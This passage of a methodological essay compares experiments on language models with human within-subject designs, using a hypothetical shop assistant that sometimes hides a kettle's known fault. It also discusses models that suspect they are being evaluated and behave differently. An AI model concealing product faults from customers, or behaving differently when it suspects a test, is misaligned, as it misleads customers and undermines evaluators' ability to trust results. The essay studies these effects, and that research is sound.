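Scoring errors can also make a dilemma look locked. The researchers' first scoring program counted any A or B in a reply as an answer, even in refusals such as "I cannot reduce this choice to A or B". As a result, one dilemma looked locked for Claude Haiku 4.5 when the model had mostly declined to choose.

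Swapping the options is still worthwhile, because a model that always answers "B" would appear to firmly prefer the option in that position if the researcher tested only one order. But the researcher has to look at the results for each order separately before averaging them.

### What should the researcher report?

For the kettle study, she should report:

- The first measurements, 85 and 62, and the clean gap of 23, with a note on how she put the rating on the 0–100 scale.
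- The gap in each order, 7 and 14.7, and both carryovers in their original units.
- For any question with labeled options, the results for each arrangement and the share of items where the model gave the same letter in both, compared with the share expected by chance.

If she also reports the average of 10.8, she should say that it equals the clean gap only if the two carryovers are equal, and that here they differ by about 24 points. She should calculate the gap in each order before averaging, because pooling all the conversations would give more weight to the order she ran more often. If she had run 150 conversations with the rating first and 50 with the customer first, the rating-first order would count three times as much, and the pooled gap would be 8.9.

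The average can still be useful if both orders occur equally often in the setting she wants to describe. Greenwald makes a similar point about research on persuasion, where people often see several messages together, as on a newspaper's opinion page. If half of the shop's customers asked about the assistant's openness before describing their problem and half afterwards, 10.8 would be the average gap in those conversations. It would not describe the assistant's behavior with customers who only ask about the kettle.

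## Where does the comparison with human within-subject experiments break down?

Researchers developed counterbalancing and crossover trials for people, who remember previous questions and can't return to an earlier state. Researchers can restart a model from a stored prefix, but models also differ from people in ways these designs don't account for.

### What do the human designs solve?

Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, considers a fourth grader who could spend a year on either a new arithmetic program or the standard one. The effect of the new program on her is the test score she would get after it minus the score she would get after the standard one. She will take only one of them that year, so nobody can observe both scores. Holland calls this the fundamental problem of causal inference.

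He describes two ways around it. The statistical solution is to assign many children to the programs at random and compare the averages, which estimates the average effect but not the effect on any one child. The scientific solution relies on assumptions about how units respond. Experimenters can test one unit twice if its response doesn't depend on when it is tested (temporal stability) and isn't affected by the earlier treatment and measurement (causal transience). They can also compare two units that would respond identically (unit homogeneity). Light switches usually satisfy temporal stability and causal transience, so flicking one is enough to learn what it does. People often don't, so a within-subject experiment has to deal with any lasting effects of the first treatment.

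According to *Design, Analysis, and Reporting of Crossover Trials for Inclusion in a Meta-Analysis* (2015), a crossover drug trial with half as many participants can in theory match the precision of a trial with separate groups, and it can need even fewer because one person's results usually vary less than results from different people. But if an active drug is still working when the placebo period begins, the placebo will seem effective, so researchers leave a washout period between treatments. ICH's *Bioequivalence for Immediate-Release Solid Oral Dosage Forms* (2024), an international guideline for comparing two versions of a drug, suggests at least five elimination half-lives, after which about 3% of the drug remains in the body. If that would take too long, the guideline allows separate groups.

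No one knows how long the effect of a question lasts, so psychologists who worry about the effect of a pretest need a method other than waiting for it to wear off. In *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Research*, Campbell and Stanley (1963) recommend a design that Solomon published in 1949, which randomly assigns participants to four groups. Two groups take a pretest and two don't. One group of each kind receives the treatment, and all four take the posttest. Comparing the posttest scores shows the effect of the pretest alone and whether it changed the effect of the treatment.

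In one survey experiment, Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler told some respondents that foreign aid makes up about 1% of the US federal budget. In the sample from the online panel Prolific, this raised support for foreign aid by 0.111 on a scale from 0 to 1 among people who had not yet given an opinion, and by 0.068 among those who had. In the other two samples, the effect was also smaller among people who had already given an opinion, but those differences were not statistically significant.

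The shop researcher could use the same design to test a message reminding the assistant to be open with customers. She would run the four groups as branches of one prefix, with the rating question as the pretest. Suppose she gets these disclosure rates:

| | No reminder | Reminder |
|---|---|---|
| No rating question | 62% | 80% |
| Rating question first | 78% | 84% |

The reminder raises disclosure by 18 points in ordinary conversations but only 6 after a rating question. If she always asked for a rating first, she might advise the shop that the reminder is hardly worth adding.

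Campbell and Stanley use the four-group design partly to estimate how much people change between the pretest and the posttest for other reasons, such as getting older or hearing the news. A stored prefix doesn't change over time, so for a model this comparison could only detect changes in the service or the files. They also doubt that the extra information always justifies more than twice the effort of running only the two groups without a pretest, but with a model, running two more branches usually takes little extra effort.

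### The question-behavior effect

Psychologists have also studied whether asking people about a behavior changes it, which is the human counterpart of forward carryover. *The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior* (Wood, Conner and colleagues, 2015) describes a study in which asking students whether they intended to exercise raised the share who reported exercising two months later from 14% to 26%. Across 116 published tests, the average effect was 0.24 standard deviations. Wood and colleagues found little support for any of the several explanations they tested, including that the question brings an attitude to mind and that people want to avoid contradicting themselves.

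Later evidence suggests a smaller effect, at least for health. *Asking questions changes health-related behavior* (Miles, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2020) combined 43 randomized trials with about 104,000 participants and found an effect of 0.06 (95% interval 0.02 to 0.09). It also found signs that studies with positive results were more likely to be published. The effect was −0.02 (−0.07 to 0.04) in the six preregistered trials and 0.09 in the other 37. The effect in people may be real for some behaviors, but the most careful studies give little reason to expect it in general.

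Models can react much more strongly than people. For a yes-or-no behavior, an effect of 0.24 standard deviations is roughly the difference between 55% and 44%, and an effect of 0.06 is the difference between 55% and 52%. In Kocielnik and colleagues' experiment, a general personality questionnaire reduced how often models gave in to the user from 55% to 17%.

However, the two kinds of study measure behavior after different delays. The models began the task with the questionnaire still in their context. In nine of the ten trials that Miles and colleagues added to an earlier review, researchers measured people's behavior at least four weeks after asking the questions. A small effect in people weeks later is therefore a poor guide to how much a questionnaire affects a model's next reply.

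### Does a fork solve the fundamental problem?

Forking solves much of this problem. The shop researcher can draw as many replies as she likes from the same prefix, both with and without the rating question, so she can estimate the outcome distribution for each condition. A researcher could observe only one score for the fourth grader, under one program.

The experimenter can also check assumptions that Holland considered untestable in most settings. If the two prefixes match character by character and she also controls the software and files, that is strong evidence of homogeneity. She can run identical arms at different times to test whether the responses are stable and whether earlier runs affect later ones.

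But she still can't observe what would have happened in a particular run if she had asked the questions differently. Suppose the assistant hid the kettle's fault in one isolated run, and she wants to know whether it would have disclosed the fault if she had asked for a rating first. The disclosure rates, 62% in isolated runs and 78% after the rating question, only put bounds on that probability. The assistant hides the fault in 38 of every 100 isolated runs. It would have to disclose the fault in at least 16 of those 38 after the rating question to bring the total to 78, but it could do so in all 38 if it also hid the fault in 22 of the runs where it had disclosed it. The probability is therefore between 42% and 100%.

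To get one number, she has to assume how the random draws in one branch correspond to those in the other. For a one-word answer, the coupled sampler described earlier gives 42%, while independent draws give 78%. Both figures fit the data, and more runs would not help her choose between them. She can report that the rating question raised the disclosure rate by 16 points, but she shouldn't claim to know that it would have changed the outcome for a particular customer.

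### Why don't filler turns work as a washout?

Deleting a rating question from a language model's context works better than any washout in a drug trial. It takes no time and removes the question completely, whereas a washout can leave about 3% of the drug in the body and requires the patient to go without treatment. *Bayesian Models for N-of-1 Trials* (2022) explains that when a patient can't safely stop treatment between two drugs, researchers may ignore the first measurements after each switch. They then have to assume how long the first drug's effects last, which they can't test.

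The deletion has to be complete, though. If the researcher keeps both measurements in one conversation, the rating stays in the context even with ten unrelated turns between it and the customer's question. Adding filler is reasonable with people, who might forget their first answer. Jordan and colleagues varied how much other material, including questions about American football, came between their repeated questions. They expected more distance to reduce the pressure to be consistent, but concluded that repeated measurement is suitable even for very short surveys.

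The rating question and its answer stay in the model's context, so the model doesn't need to remember them. Their influence may weaken as other text accumulates, but this isn't guaranteed, and the researcher has no known rate of decay for calculating how much filler to add. The filler can also affect the reply, as the personality questionnaire did. If the conversation gets long enough that the software drops the oldest turns, the rating may be lost, but the shop's records could be lost too.

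The researcher can measure how well the filler works by comparing two more arms, one with the rating followed by the filler and one with the filler alone. If the difference in disclosure is 3 points instead of 16, the filler has weakened the carryover for this model and this prefix. She would need to repeat the test for another model.

### What does a reset leave in place?

Resetting the context doesn't undo training. If a model has learned from its training text what a personality questionnaire looks like and how people tend to answer one, that knowledge is in the weights and therefore in every arm. The shop researcher has no version of her model that was trained without questionnaires to use as a comparison. Researchers who study people can at least compare participants with different amounts of survey experience. Jordan and colleagues' typical Prolific respondent had taken 30 surveys in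 the past month, while the typical member of their AmeriSpeak panel had taken two.

Holland distinguishes causes, which an experimenter could in principle have changed for a given unit, from attributes, which she could not. For someone testing a finished model, the model's training is an attribute. A developer could train a second version on data without any questionnaires, but that would be an expensive experiment comparing two different sets of weights.

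This familiarity is the same in both arms, but it cancels when she subtracts one disclosure rate from the other only if it doesn't change the effect of the question. A well-known honesty scale might lead the model to draw on text about honest behavior, while a question she has just written might not. She can test this by running the elicitation-first arm once with each. This would show whether the carryover depends on using a well-known scale, though it would not remove the model's general familiarity with rating scales.

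The text that remains after a reset also matters. An isolated arm contains no other measurement, but even a bare question gives the model some idea of the situation. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the situation affects preferences by asking five models to choose between two options, such as which of two countries has a more interesting culture. The models made each choice as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or in a "neutral" version that contained only the question.

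For Llama 3.3 70B, the researchers compared the effect of these contexts with two smaller changes:

| What changed | Tests with a significant change in the country preferences |
|---|---|
| The context | 22 of 60 (37%) |
| The wording of the prompt | 3 of 30 (10%) |
| The temperature | 8 of 150 (5%) |

The last figure is about what chance alone would produce at the 5% significance level. All five models favored richer countries (the "Global North") more in the neutral version than they did on average across the contexts. Someone who treated the neutral version as a baseline would therefore have overestimated this tendency in the other contexts.

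Trhlik and colleagues also had the models rank 50 outcomes, including deaths prevented, money gained and changes to AI systems. The overall rankings were very similar across contexts (average correlation 0.96), but some comparisons changed in ways that matter for safety. In the school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death in six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions in the video script and for none in the other three contexts.

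The experiment can't show whether the context changed the models' preferences or only their guesses about what the user wanted to read. A video script is written in the user's voice, so a model could reasonably choose what it thinks the user would say. Either way, removing the shop's instructions would not make the shop researcher's isolated arm neutral, and it would put the model in a situation that no customer will encounter.

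A model may also suspect it is being tested when nobody has asked about its values. For example, a customer who asks about the one product with a fault in its record might look like part of an evaluation. Models sometimes say they suspect this during evaluations, and their results are then a weaker guide to how they behave in real use.

Such suspicion could distort the carryover as well as the baseline. Chupilkin found that announcing a test can change a model's answers considerably. If the kettle scenario already makes the assistant suspicious in the isolated arm, disclosure may be high there, and a rating question can't add much suspicion. The researcher might then find almost no carryover and wrongly conclude that asking about values would not affect the assistant in a real shop. If she can read the model's reasoning, she can count how often it mentions a test in each arm, but it may suspect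 a test without mentioning it.

Psychologists face a similar problem, because people in experiments usually know they are in one. Psychologists can sometimes observe people who don't know they are being studied. The shop researcher could similarly build her scenarios from real customer conversations, with permission, and check whether the disclosure rate differs from that in her invented ones.

### What carries over unchanged?

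Despite these differences, the basic rules of a good experiment also apply to models. In Holland's account, random assignment works because it makes the choice of treatment independent of how each unit would respond. A forked design has less need for randomization to make the groups alike, because its runs start from identical prefixes. But shuffling the order of the runs still prevents a slow change in the service from coinciding with one arm.

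Excluding runs afterward can undo this protection, just as dropouts can in a study of people. Suppose the assistant refuses to give a rating in 10% of the elicitation-first runs, and the researcher discards them. That arm now contains only runs in which the assistant cooperated, while the isolated arm remains unfiltered. If the assistant also tends to disclose more when it cooperates, the difference between the arms will look like carryover even if the rating question had no effect. The researcher should score the kettle reply in every run, including those without a valid rating.

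Blinding is partly easier with models. A participant in a drug trial may guess which treatment she is getting or hear about the other one from someone in the waiting room. The assistant in one branch has no access to the other branches unless they share files or memory. The person or model scoring the replies still needs to be blinded, for the same reason as in a clinical trial.

Reporting standards for human trials also apply to language models. The checklist in *Reporting of cluster randomised crossover trials* (2025) covers the order of the treatments, the number of groups assigned to each order, the length of any washout and the possibility of carryover. For the shop, the researcher would report the number of runs in each order and the point to which she reset the context, along with the separate results for each order.

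### What counts as the subject?

The same checklist includes the unit of randomization, which is harder to identify for a model. A thousand runs can look like a survey of a thousand people, and Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2023) tested whether they could serve as one in *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model*. They gave 14 psychology studies to text-davinci-003, an early OpenAI model, and ran each study about 1,000 separate times at a temperature of 1.

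"Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model" reports 14 psychology studies run on GPT-3.5. Six of them could not be analyzed as planned because nearly every run gave the same answer. When asked about its political views, the model called itself conservative in 99.6% of runs, but when the order of the options was reversed, it called itself liberal in 99.3%. A pollster who got either result from 1,000 people would have learned something about the population, whereas these runs mainly repeated one model's most probable answer to one version of the question.

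Even when the model's answers varied, the results were hard to compare with those from people. In a study of how generous different gifts seem, the effect was 0.78 standard deviations in a large sample of people and 9.25 in the model. As with GPT-4o's ratings of Putin, the model's figure is so large partly because its standard deviation is taken across runs, which don't differ in taste and income as people do. Another study asked about satisfaction with one's relationship and with life as a whole, in both orders. The order had no clear effect on the correlation between the model's two answers, but the correlation was negative in the model and positive in people.

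Text-davinci-003 is long out of date, and newer models may give more varied answers. The problem with counting runs as people doesn't depend on its age, however. What the runs do represent depends on what the researcher treats as the subject:

| Subject | What one run is | How to get more subjects |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation | One subject | Run the prefix again |
| The persona | One observation of a written character | Write more personas |
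| The weights | One observation of a model | Test more models |

Treating each conversation as a subject makes sense if the shop wants to know what its customers will experience. Each customer starts a new conversation, so 1,000 runs can stand for 1,000 customers asking the same question about the kettle. The ordered arms are then within-subject, because both measurements take place in one conversation, and comparing them with the isolated arm is between-subject.

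Personas are useful for studying how a model plays different characters, but they are a doubtful substitute for a sample of people. The researcher decides which characters exist and how they differ, and those differences may not affect the model's answers. In a follow-up, Park and colleagues took one of the questions that had a near-unanimous answer and changed the demographic details that preceded it in the prompt, but the answer stayed the same.

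If the subject is the weights, every arm tests the same subject, and a study of one model has a sample size of one. Kocielnik and colleagues tested 11 models, so they had at most 11 independent subjects for a claim about language models in general, however many runs they collected. The effective number may be smaller, because models from one developer can share training data and methods. Models from different developers can also share tendencies, like the shift between contexts that Trhlik and colleagues found in all five models they tested.

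The closest human design may be the cluster crossover trial, in which whole groups, such as hospitals, switch from one treatment to another. The model's weights correspond to the hospital, and its conversations correspond to the patients. Researchers running these trials have to report whether they measured the same patients in each period or different ones, a distinction that resembles the one between same-context and fresh-context pairs. A trial in one hospital can estimate the effect there very precisely, even if it reveals little about other hospitals.

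Testing more models is not always better, though. Holland warns that when effects vary between units, even a perfectly estimated average may be irrelevant to the one unit of interest. If the shop uses a single model, it would learn more about its customers from 1,000 conversations with that model than from an average over 11 models.
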